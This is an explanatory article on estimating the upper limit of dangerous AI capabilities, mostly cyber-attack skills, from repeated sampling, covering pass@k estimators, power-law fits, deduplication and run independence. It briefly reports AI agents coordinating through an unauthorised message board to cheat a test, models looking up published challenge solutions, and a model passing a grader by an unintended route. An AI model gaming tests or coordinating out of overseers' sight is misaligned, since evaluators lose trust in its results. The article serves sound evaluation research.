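# Estimating the Upper Limit of Dangerous AI Capabilities from Repeated Sampling

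## What a discovery curve shows and what evaluators want from it

To test an artificial intelligence (AI) model by repeated sampling, an evaluator gives it the same task many times and records each result. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its results can vary, and a model that fails thirty times may succeed on the thirty-first. Companies, government institutes and universities use the method to measure dangerous capabilities, meaning skills that could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into a network or finding unknown flaws in widely used software.

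Evaluators can pay for only a limited number of attempts. They may make ten attempts at each task in a test, or search one program a thousand times, while an attacker with access to the model may make thousands more attempts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, note that some AI systems handle billions of interactions a day and that sampling at that scale can be prohibitively expensive. When the budget runs out, the number of discoveries is usually still rising, and the evaluator has to judge how much further it would rise.

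An attempt, or run, is one independent trial of a model on a task or target, under a fixed prompt, tool set and budget. The success probability, p, is the chance that one attempt at a given task succeeds. Elicitation is the effort evaluators spend to draw out what a model can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists techniques such as better prompts, access to a command line or the internet, and scaffolds, which are programs that lead a model through a task step by step. Fine-tuning, longer runs and more attempts also count as elicitation. A discovery curve plots the number of tasks solved, or of distinct findings made, against attempts or computing power. Its ceiling is the most the model could achieve with unlimited attempts under a stated form of elicitation.

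That last qualification matters because the same model has different curves under different set-ups. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes running OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on about 3,300 lines of Linux kernel code containing a flaw that Heelan had already found by hand. The model reported the flaw in 8 runs. When Heelan supplied about 12,000 lines, including the flawed code, the model reported it in 1 run out of 100. One success is weak evidence for any exact rate, but if p was really about 1%, an evaluator who stopped after ten runs would have had a 90% chance of seeing no success, while an attacker who made a thousand runs would almost certainly have seen at least one.

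### Two kinds of data

Some evaluations use a fixed list of tasks, each of which the model either solves or does not. In AISI's capture-the-flag challenges, for example, the model must break into a test system and retrieve a hidden string. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, averaged over five runs. It also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 3 of 10 attempts. With a fixed list, the evaluator knows the total number of tasks, and the curve cannot pass 100%. The evaluator does not know which of the unsolved tasks the model would solve with more attempts.

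Other evaluations are open-ended searches, in which nobody knows how many things there are to find. Heelan's experiment became one by accident when a report from the larger prompt described a second flaw, similar to the known one, that Heelan had not been aware of. The benchmark could not have scored this flaw because it was not on any list. In such a search, evaluators merge duplicates and count findings, which are distinct, verified results such as software vulnerabilities. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. They spent under $20,000 and obtained a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but they point out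 that nobody could have picked out that run beforehand.

Repeating an identical search shows how such a curve rises. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports ten scans of Pillow, a Python library for handling images, with the same model and configuration each time. A single scan flagged between 125 and 147 places in the code as buggy. All ten together flagged 243, and only 56 of those appeared in every scan. Averaged over the possible orderings, the second scan added 32 new places and the third 18. Five scans covered about 208 of the 243, which leaves some seven new places for each of the last five. The gains were shrinking but had not stopped. (These are the model's own judgments, so the number of real vulnerabilities need not grow in proportion.)

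Predicting where a discovery curve will end from its recent slope is risky. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 12 components of the Windows kernel. Each model worked without the source code and had a budget of 3 million output tokens (the fragments of text that a model produces) for each component. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 51 distinct bugs in the first million tokens per component and 22 in the second. An evaluator who stopped there would have had some reason to think that few bugs were left to find, but the model found 43 more in the third million. xAI's Grok 4.7 found 18, then 6, then 1. That does look like a plateau, but only for Grok 4.7 under that set-up, because the same components held at least 116 bugs that GPT-6 Sol could find. A flat curve can mean that a model has run out of bugs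 it is able to find while many remain in the software.

### Four quantities that an evaluator might want

"How much more could the model do?" can stand for four different questions, and the answers need different methods.

An evaluator may want to predict the success rate at a specified larger number of attempts. For example, the evaluator might give a model ten attempts at each of 200 tasks, then estimate what share of them a plausible attacker would solve at least once with a thousand attempts at each. Fitted pass@k models estimate this share from how p, the chance of success on a single attempt, varies across tasks. Evaluators may also worry that one of the millions of queries sent to a released model will produce a catastrophic output. Extreme-value forecasts estimate this risk by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a smaller sample.

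For an open-ended search, the corresponding question is how many new findings a given amount of extra effort, such as ten more scans of Pillow, would bring. Unseen-species estimators from ecology estimate this from the number of findings that appeared in only one or two runs. Growth models from software testing fit a formula that relates the expected number of bugs found to testing effort.

The ceiling is harder to estimate. On a fixed list it is the share of tasks with p above zero, and no practical test can tell a task with p of one in a million from an impossible one. In an open-ended search, evaluators can estimate it with capture-recapture methods, which infer the total from the overlap between separate searches, with unseen-species estimators, or from the level at which a fitted growth model flattens out. But the curve may never flatten. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026)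 had models search 20 software repositories for bugs repeatedly, and on average only 57% of one run's findings recurred in another run for one model and 63% for a second. A statistical model with a stable core of likely findings and an infinite pool of rare ones described the process well. Real programs have a finite number of bugs, but if a formula with no ceiling fits the observed runs well, those runs are a poor guide to where the ceiling lies.

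Last, evaluators want the total that the model could reach under better elicitation, such as a stronger scaffold or much longer runs. They cannot extrapolate this total from the existing curve, because every point on it comes from the old set-up. They have to change the elicitation and run the test again.

### Pass@k and why the average is not enough

Pass@k is the standard measure of success over repeated attempts on a fixed list. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) traces it to the paper by Chen and colleagues on Codex, an OpenAI model that wrote computer code. For a single task it is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so if the attempts are independent, all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and

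pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Averaging this quantity over a set of tasks gives pass@k, the expected share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. The formula assumes that p stays the same across attempts. Kazdan and colleagues point out that it therefore doesn't cover methods in which the model or the attacker learns from earlier failures, for example by revising a prompt after each refusal.

An evaluator who has made n attempts at a task and seen c successes can estimate pass@k without knowing p. The estimate is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n on record, include at least one of the successes:

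1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Heelan's 8 successes in 100 runs give a pass@10 of about 58%. The estimate exists only for k up to n, so a record of 100 runs gives no direct value for pass@1,000.

Putting the average success rate across tasks into the formula for a single task can give the wrong answer, as three hypothetical task sets show. In all three, the average success rate is 10%.

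| Task set | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has p = 0.1 | 10% | 41% | 65% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| Half the tasks have p = 0.2, half have p = 0 | 10% | 34% | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| p varies as Beta(1,9) | 10% | 36% | 53% | 92% | 99% |

Beta(1,9) is a smooth distribution between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.1 and most of its weight near zero. If p follows this distribution, the average of (1 − p)^k is 9/(k + 9), so pass@k is k/(k + 9). Nearly 9% of tasks have p below 0.01, and these make up most of the tasks still unsolved after a hundred attempts.

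After five attempts per task, the set with impossible tasks and the Beta(1,9) set differ by about two tasks in a hundred, a gap that chance could easily produce or hide, even though the first set has a ceiling of 50% and the second has a ceiling of 100%. The shortcut gives the figures in the top row whichever set the evaluator has. Those figures are the highest possible for any given average, because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises more and more slowly as p grows. Kazdan and colleagues note that for large k, the result depends almost entirely on how many tasks have p close to zero. It hardly matters whether an easy task has p of 0.25 or 0.75.

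Real models show the same gap between the average and the ceiling. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) followed a model through reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards correct answers. The model's pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell. It had become more reliable on problems it could already solve, but it solved fewer of the hard ones when given many tries. Researchers still disagree about how general this is. On 1,060 newer competition problems, *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) found statistical support for such a reversal in two models with 1.5 billion parameters, but not in two with 7 billion. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found the opposite reversal in one category of tasks for AI agents. The untrained agent scored 36.3% at one attempt against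 33.5% for the trained one, but at 64 attempts the trained agent led by four percentage points. So a ranking of models by single-attempt score may not hold for an attacker who can make many attempts.

### Lower bounds and upper bounds

A lower bound is a value the true figure cannot fall below, and an upper bound is one it cannot exceed. Testing naturally produces lower bounds, because a completed attack shows that the model is capable of it, while a failure may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the evaluator stopped too early, wrote a poor prompt or set too small a budget. AISI's *More compute, more capability* therefore describes a score as a lower bound when the curve it comes from is still rising.

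A safety decision needs an upper bound. A company that wants to release a model without special safeguards has to argue that the harm the model enables will stay under some limit. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as a procedure that produces a numerical upper bound on the score particular models will reach on some measure of risk in a particular deployment.

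The bound that evaluators have is looser than the one they need, partly because the number of attempts is limited. An evaluator who sees no successes in n independent attempts can use statistics to put an upper limit on the per-attempt success probability p, but that limit may still be too loose for the purpose. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, applied such tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited negative results rested on too few trials to support the policy claims attached to them. Guarantees over a whole budget of attempts also depend on assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives some of these guarantees and warns that a certified budget can change substantially when the assumptions do.

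The other gap comes from elicitation, and more identical attempts do not close it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds because there is no principled way to tell whether an evaluator has drawn out everything a model can do. They cite a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several.

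Barnett and Thiergart's argument is strongest against bounds on everything a model could ever do. Such bounds matter most if the worry is a model acting on its own, since it might use abilities that no human tester drew out. For misuse by people, it would be enough to show that attackers with certain resources could not get more out of the model than the testers did. They accept that this is possible in principle, for instance if testers can fine-tune the model and attackers cannot. But they doubt that current evaluations achieve it, and theft of the model would remove the testers' advantage.

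Developers sometimes use the term "upper bound" more loosely. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it assesses the capabilities of its GPT-5.6 models at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". Testing at the highest setting is sensible because it removes one cause of underestimation. But the score still comes from a limited number of attempts with one set of tools, and an attacker with more attempts or more tools may exceed it.

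## Setting up the runs and recording the results

Extrapolating a discovery curve assumes that further attempts would resemble the recorded ones, so the recorded attempts have to be made under the same conditions. If an evaluator improves the prompt after the seventh of twenty runs, the later findings reflect both the better prompt and the extra attempts, and no formula applied to the combined curve can separate the two effects.

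### What to hold fixed

The model version, prompt, tools and budget per run have to stay the same throughout. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, lists other settings that are easier to overlook, including the company that hosts the model, the reasoning effort (how much the model works through a problem before answering) and whether safeguards are on. The host matters because two companies can serve the same model with different limits on input length or with less precise arithmetic, so an evaluator who switches hosts halfway may be testing a weaker model without knowing it. The guide also warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from the choice of words, so one run at that setting is still only one sample.

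Evaluators often need to improve a prompt or scaffold, but they should finish before starting the runs they will report. NAAIMES recommends tuning on one set of tasks and reporting results from another, and calls neglecting this rule one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Without this separation, an evaluator who adjusts the prompt until the model solves a task would record that success as if it came from an ordinary attempt. AISI's protocol includes a pilot study, which can reveal a broken tool with little effort before it spoils a thousand runs.

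The budget per run needs the same care, because many short runs are no substitute for a long one. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) gives an example from fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. On a small image converter, the median run of a popular fuzzer had found no crashes after 13 hours but 40 after 20 hours. At least half of all ten-hour runs would have found nothing, however many the testers made. Evaluators should also log any run that ends early, because without a log they can't tell whether it missed enough to matter. In two of the ten Pillow scans in *The History Is the Detector*, the model left 21 and 7 of 8,115 candidate places unjudged, which is too few to matter.

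Repeated runs cannot find anything that the set-up keeps from the model. The version of Pillow in those scans contained 21 vulnerabilities that were discovered later. Before consulting the model, the scanning system uses fixed rules to pick out suspicious places in the code, and this step passed on only 5 of the 21. Over ten runs, the model flagged 4 of those 5 at least once. More runs would not have found the 16 that the rules missed.

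### What counts as a success

On a fixed list of tasks, an automated grader usually decides whether an attempt succeeded, and graders sometimes pass failed attempts or reject successful ones. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own logs for false successes and found that GPT-5 and o3 had solved capture-the-flag challenges by looking up published solutions online. In another test, GPT-4o was supposed to make a server unresponsive by exploiting a particular flaw. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server went down, and the grader counted this as a success.

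Such cases were rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks. But a rare false success distorts a forecast for many attempts more than it distorts an average success rate. If a model has no real successes in a hundred attempts at a task, one false success raises its measured success rate by only one percentage point, but changes the task from unsolved to solved at pass@100.

The opposite mistake is a task that no attempt can pass, for example because the grader expects a file somewhere the instructions never mention. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns that when a leading model scores 0% over many trials, the usual cause is a broken task, not an incapable model. Evaluators can prove that a task is solvable by running a reference solution, a known answer, through the grader. This check matters most when arguing that a model lacks a dangerous skill, because a broken task also produces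 a long row of failures.

### Why the runs must be independent

Most estimators use how often findings recur to gauge how much remains unseen. This works only if each run reaches its findings independently, so every run should start from the same files, with an empty memory and no access to other runs' output.

If an evaluator accidentally records each of twenty runs twice, every finding appears at least twice in the forty-run record. With no singletons (findings that appear in only one run), the search looks as if it has found nearly everything. Runs that read and repeat earlier results cause a milder form of the same error. Telling each run to skip what earlier runs found causes the opposite error, because almost every finding is then a singleton and the search looks as if it has barely begun.

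Shared memory is still worth testing, because a real attacker would keep notes. In *From Controlled to the Wild*, Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that do penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). They suggest repeating runs without memory to isolate the benefit of chance variation, and with memory to see whether notes help, but they tried only runs without memory. Merging three of these runs nearly doubled the share of known vulnerabilities that one agent found. To study an attacker who keeps notes, an evaluator can treat a chain of linked sessions as one attempt and repeat the chain from a blank state.

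Runs on separate machines are not necessarily independent. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate sandboxes used a shared message board that nobody had authorised. Within four hours, the agents had a universal cheat for ExploitGym, the test they were working on. Once such a cheat circulates, a thousand successes may amount to one discovery. Information can also pass between runs by accident. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* discusses Anthropic's observation that some commercial websites turn search queries into permanent public pages. An agent with internet access can therefore leave traces of its search that later runs may come across.

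Findings from a single run are often not independent. The Pillow scanner gave the model its candidates in batches. When the model changed its verdict on one candidate between runs, it tended to change its verdicts on others in the same batch too (a correlation of 0.71), while verdicts in different batches were practically unrelated. Ten findings from one run may therefore come from one good line of reasoning, so the evaluator should count runs and record for each finding only whether a run made it. Clustered findings will still make the totals vary more than the same number of independent findings would.

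### The record to keep

The basic record is a table with a row for each finding and a column for each run, where each cell shows whether that run made that finding. In an invented example, twenty independent runs on one codebase produce 60 verified findings. Of these, 30 appear in only one run, 12 in two, 7 in three, 4 in four, 3 in five, 2 in six, 1 in seven and 1 in ten.

How many findings would the evaluator have expected after only ten runs? Pick ten of the twenty at random. A finding that appeared in j runs is missing from the smaller record if all ten picks fall among the 20 − j runs that did not make it, which happens with probability

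C(20 − j, 10) / C(20, 10).

For a singleton this is one half. For a doubleton it is 10/20 × 9/19, or about 24%.

| Runs in which the finding appeared | Findings | Chance that ten runs miss it | Expected number missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 50% | 15.0 |
| 2 | 12 | 24% | 2.8 |
| 3 | 7 | 11% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4% | 0.2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2% | under 0.1 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.5% | under 0.1 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.2% | under 0.1 |
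| 10 | 1 | under 0.001% | under 0.1 |
| All | 60 | | 18.8 |

Ten runs would make about 41 of the 60 findings and miss about 19. The same calculation gives 6.75 findings for one run, 26 for five and 52 for fifteen. These averages form a smooth discovery curve that does not depend on the order of the runs.

None of this is possible with only the final total of 60. Another search might also reach 60 findings in twenty runs, but with 2 singletons and 58 findings that kept recurring. In the invented record, each run contributed an average of 30/20 = 1.5 findings that no other run made, compared with 2/20 = 0.1 in the other search. The first search is plainly still productive, while the second is nearly exhausted. *STADS* (2018), which applies methods for counting species to software testing, likewise divides the number of singletons by the number of test inputs to estimate the chance that the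 next input reveals something new.

Real records can have an even higher proportion of singletons. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells code scanners, ran identical AI scans five times. The models made 158 distinct findings that matched results from the company's own scanner, and 134 of them appeared in all five runs. Another 161 findings matched nothing. Of these, 80 appeared in one run, 24 in two, 23 in three, 12 in four and 22 in five. These figures pool several models and tasks, so they do not describe a single discovery curve. The 80 singletons could be real bugs that the scanner missed or false alarms. Both would raise an extrapolated estimate of how many findings remain undiscovered.

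### Verifying findings

Raw report counts are a poor guide to what a search has found. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compared two systems that Google runs on the part of its Chrome browser that executes JavaScript. Over six months, the AI system, BigSleep, filed 441 reports and the fuzzer, Fuzzilli, filed 316. Counting only reports classed as vulnerabilities put the fuzzer ahead, 178 to 95. When Groß then kept only those that had led to at least one fix and were not marked as duplicates or intended behaviour, BigSleep was ahead again, 45 to 37.

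Every run should go through the same checks, though some variation between runs will remain. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) applied the same review procedure to two runs of each model, and an average run contained only about 68–91% of the validated findings from both runs combined.

The record should have a separate category for findings that have not been checked. The system in *The History Is the Detector* flagged 2,933 places as buggy across 14 other programs and tried to confirm 2,125 of them by running the code. It obtained direct evidence for 644, rejected 1,099 and could not settle 382, which left 808 unchecked. Counting those 808 as false would understate what the search found, and counting them as real would probably overstate it. The record also depends on the order of checking. An evaluator who starts with findings that several runs agree on, which seems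 sensible, will confirm few singletons (findings from only one run) at first, so the record will look more complete than it is.

### Merging duplicates

After verification, the evaluator has to decide which reports describe the same bug. A good definition is that two crashing inputs reveal the same bug if one minimal fix stops both. But the fix often doesn't exist yet, so testers rely on crash signatures, which are short labels that typically combine the type of error with the names of the last few functions the program was executing.

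When crashes are identified by signature, one bug can be recorded as several. Groß describes a Fuzzilli report that the tracking system opened, then closed the same day because the crash no longer occurred. The report was most likely a duplicate of an earlier one, and fixing that bug had stopped the crash. The system had not matched the two reports because their signatures differed slightly.

Signatures can split one bug into two or merge different bugs into one. *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzers that test the software inside devices, gives an example of each error. In the first, a difference in timing makes the program execute an extra function before it crashes, so one bug gets two signatures. In the second, two memory errors corrupt the same variable, so they can get the same signature and be counted as one bug.

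*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* measured how large these errors can be. It ran 57,142 inputs that crashed cxxfilt, a small tool, on 812 successive versions of the program to see which change stopped each crash. Nine distinct fixes accounted for nearly all of the crashes. Signatures built from the top three functions gave 595 supposed bugs, and a single real bug had 362 signatures. About 16% of signatures covered more than one bug, and one of the nine bugs had no signature of its own, so a tester who relied on signatures could have discarded it as a duplicate.

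Both errors distort the singleton and doubleton counts, which matter most. If a doubleton found in runs 4 and 11 of the invented record has a different signature in each run, it becomes two singletons. The record then has 61 findings, 32 singletons and 11 doubletons, and more seems left to find. If the evaluator wrongly merges two singletons from different runs, the record has 59 findings, 28 singletons and 13 doubletons, and one real bug is missing from it. A few dozen such mistakes could create or hide most of the apparent tail.

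Counting one defect as several is tolerable to some extent in a benchmark that counts crashes, but not in a record meant for extrapolation. In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1*, Sheng, Kezic and colleagues (2026) accept a crash only if it occurs three times in a row with the same signature. This screens out flukes but also drops real bugs that crash in a different place each time. They knowingly count one defect as several when a model reaches it by different routes, because checking every root cause by hand would be impractical. They also discard the list of signatures after each run. That suits a score for single runs, but identifying which findings recur requires keeping the lists and matching them across runs.

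Conde and colleagues use a language model to help with the matching. The model lists every known vulnerability that a report might describe. An algorithm then pairs each report with at most one vulnerability, and each vulnerability with at most one report, so repeated reports don't raise the count. On 50 findings that security researchers had labelled, their chosen model made about one mistake per pass. However, the method needs a list of known vulnerabilities, and experts still have to review reports that match nothing on it, which are the reports of most interest in a search for unknown flaws.

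### False singletons in DNA data

Biologists who count microbial species by reading DNA have the same problem. A reading error can make a common species look like a new one that usually appears only once. Chiu and Chao (2016), in *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors*, note that species seen only once can make up more than 60% of the apparent species in a sample.

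Deleting all singletons is risky. *PCR Biases Distort Bacterial and Archaeal Community Structure in Pyrosequencing Datasets* tested samples of known composition. Removing the false species greatly improved the estimated total where all species were equally common, but led to a severe underestimate where some were rare. According to *Key features and guidelines for the application of microbial alpha diversity metrics*, one popular program for cleaning DNA data removes singletons and another keeps them, so researchers need to say which they used. They also need to say which rules they used to merge bugs.

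Chiu and Chao's alternative is to ignore the observed singletons and estimate their true number from the species seen two, three and four times, which are less likely to be errors. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are the expected numbers of species seen once, twice and three times in n samples, then

f₁ ≥ 2(n − 2)f₂² / (3(n − 1)f₃).

They put the observed counts into this formula and add a correction that also uses the species seen four times. The same algebra works for runs. For the invented record, with n = 20, f₂ = 12 and f₃ = 7, the lower bound is 13 and the corrected estimate is about 17. The record has 30 singletons, so an evaluator might suspect that nearly half are false. But if 5 findings instead of 7 had appeared in three runs, the estimate would have been about 30, the number recorded. With counts this small, the method can give an evaluator reason to recheck the singletons, but it cannot replace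 checking them one by one.

### How to spend the budget

With a fixed list of tasks, an evaluator can run more of the tasks, make more attempts per task, or make extra attempts at tasks that remain unsolved. The best choice depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. Suppose there are 1,000 attempts to allocate and p varies across tasks as Beta(1,9), the smooth distribution with an average of 10% described earlier. One attempt at each of 1,000 tasks estimates that average with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. The standard error rises to 1.3 points with ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, and to 3 points with a hundred attempts at each of ten tasks. More tasks are better for estimating an average, because repeated attempts at one task provide little information about the others.

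Making only one attempt per task is useless for forecasting results at many attempts, because task sets with the same average success rate but different ceilings look alike after one attempt per task. Repeated attempts at the same tasks are needed to see how p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, varies between tasks. Ten attempts at each of a hundred tasks can begin to show whether p is the same for all of them or varies as Beta(1,9).

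After those ten attempts, it makes sense to move any remaining budget to the unsolved tasks, since a long-range forecast depends on the hardest tasks. Kazdan and colleagues have an algorithm that shifts attempts in this way. The evaluator can then no longer use formulas that assume the number of attempts was fixed in advance. For example, if a task has p = 0.1 and the evaluator stops at the first success, dividing one success by the number of attempts gives 26% on average, because a success on the first or second attempt produces an estimate of 100% or 50%. A fitted model can allow for the stopping rule if the record contains every attempt at every task, including the failures.

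In an open-ended search, the choice may be between running a cheap model repeatedly and running an expensive one once. On Pillow, a scan cost about $161 with GPT-5 mini and about $900 with GPT-5.5. One GPT-5 mini scan covered 78% of what GPT-5.5 flagged, and ten together covered 97–99% of what each of the stronger models flagged. Repeating the cheap model was therefore better value in this case, although the models were making narrow yes-or-no judgments about places the system had already selected, and nobody had confirmed the results. An evaluator who wants to know the expensive model's limits still has to pay for repeated runs of that model, because how often it would find something new can't be estimated from the cheap model's curve.

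## Forecasting success on a fixed set of tasks

For a fixed list of tasks, the evaluator records the number of attempts and successes at each task. If every task has at least k attempts, these counts are enough to estimate pass@k directly. For larger k, a forecast requires an assumption about how hard the unsolved tasks are.

### Estimating pass@k within the record

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the standard estimate while testing OpenAI's Codex on 164 programming problems, with automatic tests to check each answer. They made n = 200 attempts at each problem and averaged over every possible selection of k of them, using the formula given earlier, 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), for a problem with c successes. If they had made only 100 attempts at each problem and counted the problems solved, the result would have depended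 heavily on luck. The largest version of Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100.

Substituting the observed success rate, c/n, for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k underestimates pass@k on average. Suppose a task has p = 0.5, so its true pass@2 is 75%. Two attempts produce no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two successes a quarter of the time. The formula of Chen and colleagues gives 0%, 100% and 100% in these cases, which averages to the correct 75%. Substituting c/n gives 0%, 75% and 100%, which averages to 62.5%. This average is too low because 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p grows, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

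The correct formula works only up to k = n because it involves choosing k attempts from the n recorded. No other formula based on c can be right on average for every p once k exceeds n, because the average value of any such estimate is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while (1 − p)^k has degree k.

The record also has to suit the k the evaluator cares about. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because a higher temperature makes the attempts more varied and so more likely to include one that works. An evaluator who samples at the best temperature for a single attempt will therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with hundreds. Since training can also raise one end of the pass@k curve while lowering the other, *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends reporting the whole curve from k =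 1 to k = 256.

### Power laws over thousands of attempts

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) measured how far such curves keep rising, using 10,000 attempts per task on school and competition mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. Gemma-2B, a small model from Google, solved 0.02% of the programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. The smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems, but no Pythia model solved any programming problem in 10,000 attempts.

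Many of the curves followed a simple formula,

pass@k ≈ exp(−A·k^(−a)),

with A and a positive and fitted separately for each model and set of tasks. When pass@k is close to 1, this is nearly the same as saying that the unsolved share is A·k^(−a). That is a power law: each tenfold increase in attempts divides the unsolved share by the same number. If the law held, an evaluator could estimate A and a from the first hundred attempts and read off the result for the ten-thousandth. Brown and colleagues describe the fits as less exact than the scaling laws for training, and one model's curve on formal proofs departed from the formula clearly.

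### Why the average can follow a power law

A single task can't produce a power law. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the task remains unsolved after k attempts with probability (1 − p)^k, or roughly e^(−pk) when p is small. Each extra attempt shrinks this probability by the same factor, and this exponential decline is eventually much faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the exponential decline task by task, both in the mathematics data and in records of repeated attempts to jailbreak models, or get them to break their own safety rules. Yet the averages over the same tasks mostly followed power laws.

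The difference comes from the mix of easy and hard tasks. Take a hypothetical set in which 90% of tasks have p = 0.1, 9% have p = 0.01, 0.9% have p = 0.001, and so on. After 10 attempts, 41% of the tasks remain unsolved, mostly from the easiest group. After 100 attempts, that group is almost entirely solved, and the 4.2% of tasks still unsolved come mainly from the second group. After 1,000 attempts, 0.42% remain, mainly from the third. The unsolved share of each group falls exponentially, but harder groups remain, so the total falls about tenfold with each tenfold increase in attempts.

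The general case replaces the groups with a smooth distribution of p. Suppose its density near zero is about C·p^(a−1), for some constants C and a. For large k only the tasks near zero matter, so the average probability of failure is approximately

C ∫ e^(−pk) p^(a−1) dp.

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) completes the derivation with one substitution, z = pk, which turns this into

C·k^(−a) ∫ e^(−z) z^(a−1) dz.

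The remaining integral, taken from zero to infinity, does not contain k. It is a constant, Γ(a), so the unsolved share is C·Γ(a)·k^(−a).

The exponent a measures how concentrated the tasks are near a success rate of zero. With a = 1, the density near zero is flat, and ten times as many attempts leave a tenth as many tasks unsolved. With a = 0.5, the tasks are more concentrated near zero, and the same increase in attempts leaves about a third as many unsolved. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies this shape of density near zero.

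The theory also explains an exception. Jailbreaks of Meta's Llama 3 8B succeeded faster than any power law, and in the recorded data every prompt worked at least once within the attempts allowed. The average rose this quickly because no prompts had p near 0. The curve for any finite list of tasks must eventually depart from a power law too. A list of 128 has one hardest solvable task, and once k is large enough for that task to account for most of the remaining gain, the curve either approaches 100% exponentially or levels off at the share of tasks that can be solved. A power law can therefore fit the middle of a discovery curve well and still be wrong about its end.

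### Four faults of fitting a line

The usual way to extrapolate is to plot the estimates of pass@k on logarithmic scales and fit a straight line by least squares. One of the four faults Kazdan and colleagues find in this method is that least squares treats the points as independent, although they all come from the same attempts. For a task with some successes and some failures, the estimate at one k determines the estimate at every other k, so plotting fifty points adds no information beyond the count of successes.

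Least squares also treats the points as equally noisy. With n attempts at one task, the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/n at k = 1 and (1 − p)^n − (1 − p)^(2n) at k = n. For p = 0.01 and n = 100, the variance at k = n is more than 2,000 times the variance at k = 1.

Another fault is that the data may not follow a power law, as with Llama 3 8B. Even when they do, the law holds only for large k, which a small sampling budget may never reach. Suppose the true share of tasks unsolved after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.02/k^0.1. The first term dominates when k is small, so a power law fitted to the values at k = 1 and k = 10 forecasts that 0.016% of tasks will be unsolved after 10,000 attempts. The true figure is 0.8%, fifty times as high, because the second term falls slowly and by then makes up nearly all of the unsolved share.

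Kazdan and colleagues tested a line that treats pass@k itself as a power of k, so its forecasts can exceed 100%, and they often did. The formula fitted by Brown and colleagues can't exceed 100%, so it avoids this problem, but the four faults apply to both.

### Fitting the distribution of difficulty

Schaeffer and colleagues had already suggested estimating the distribution of p instead of fitting a line to the curve. On simulated data with a known exponent, their method's relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a line. Tasks with no successes were a problem because their observed success rate is zero, where a smooth density gives no usable value. So they sorted the tasks into bins by observed success rate and fitted a Beta distribution, rescaled to end below 1, to the number of tasks in each bin.

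Kazdan and colleagues found that the uneven widths of the bins distort the result. They drew 10,000 values of p evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 100 attempts with each. The binned fit put too much weight near zero, so hard tasks looked more common than they were. On real data, it consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. For a dangerous capability, this error is worse than an overestimate because it understates what a persistent attacker could do.

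Their replacement works from the raw counts. It assumes that each task's p comes from a Beta distribution with two unknown parameters, α and β, and that the attempts at a task are independent. The probability of s successes in b attempts is then

C(b, s) × B(s + α, b − s + β) / B(α, β),

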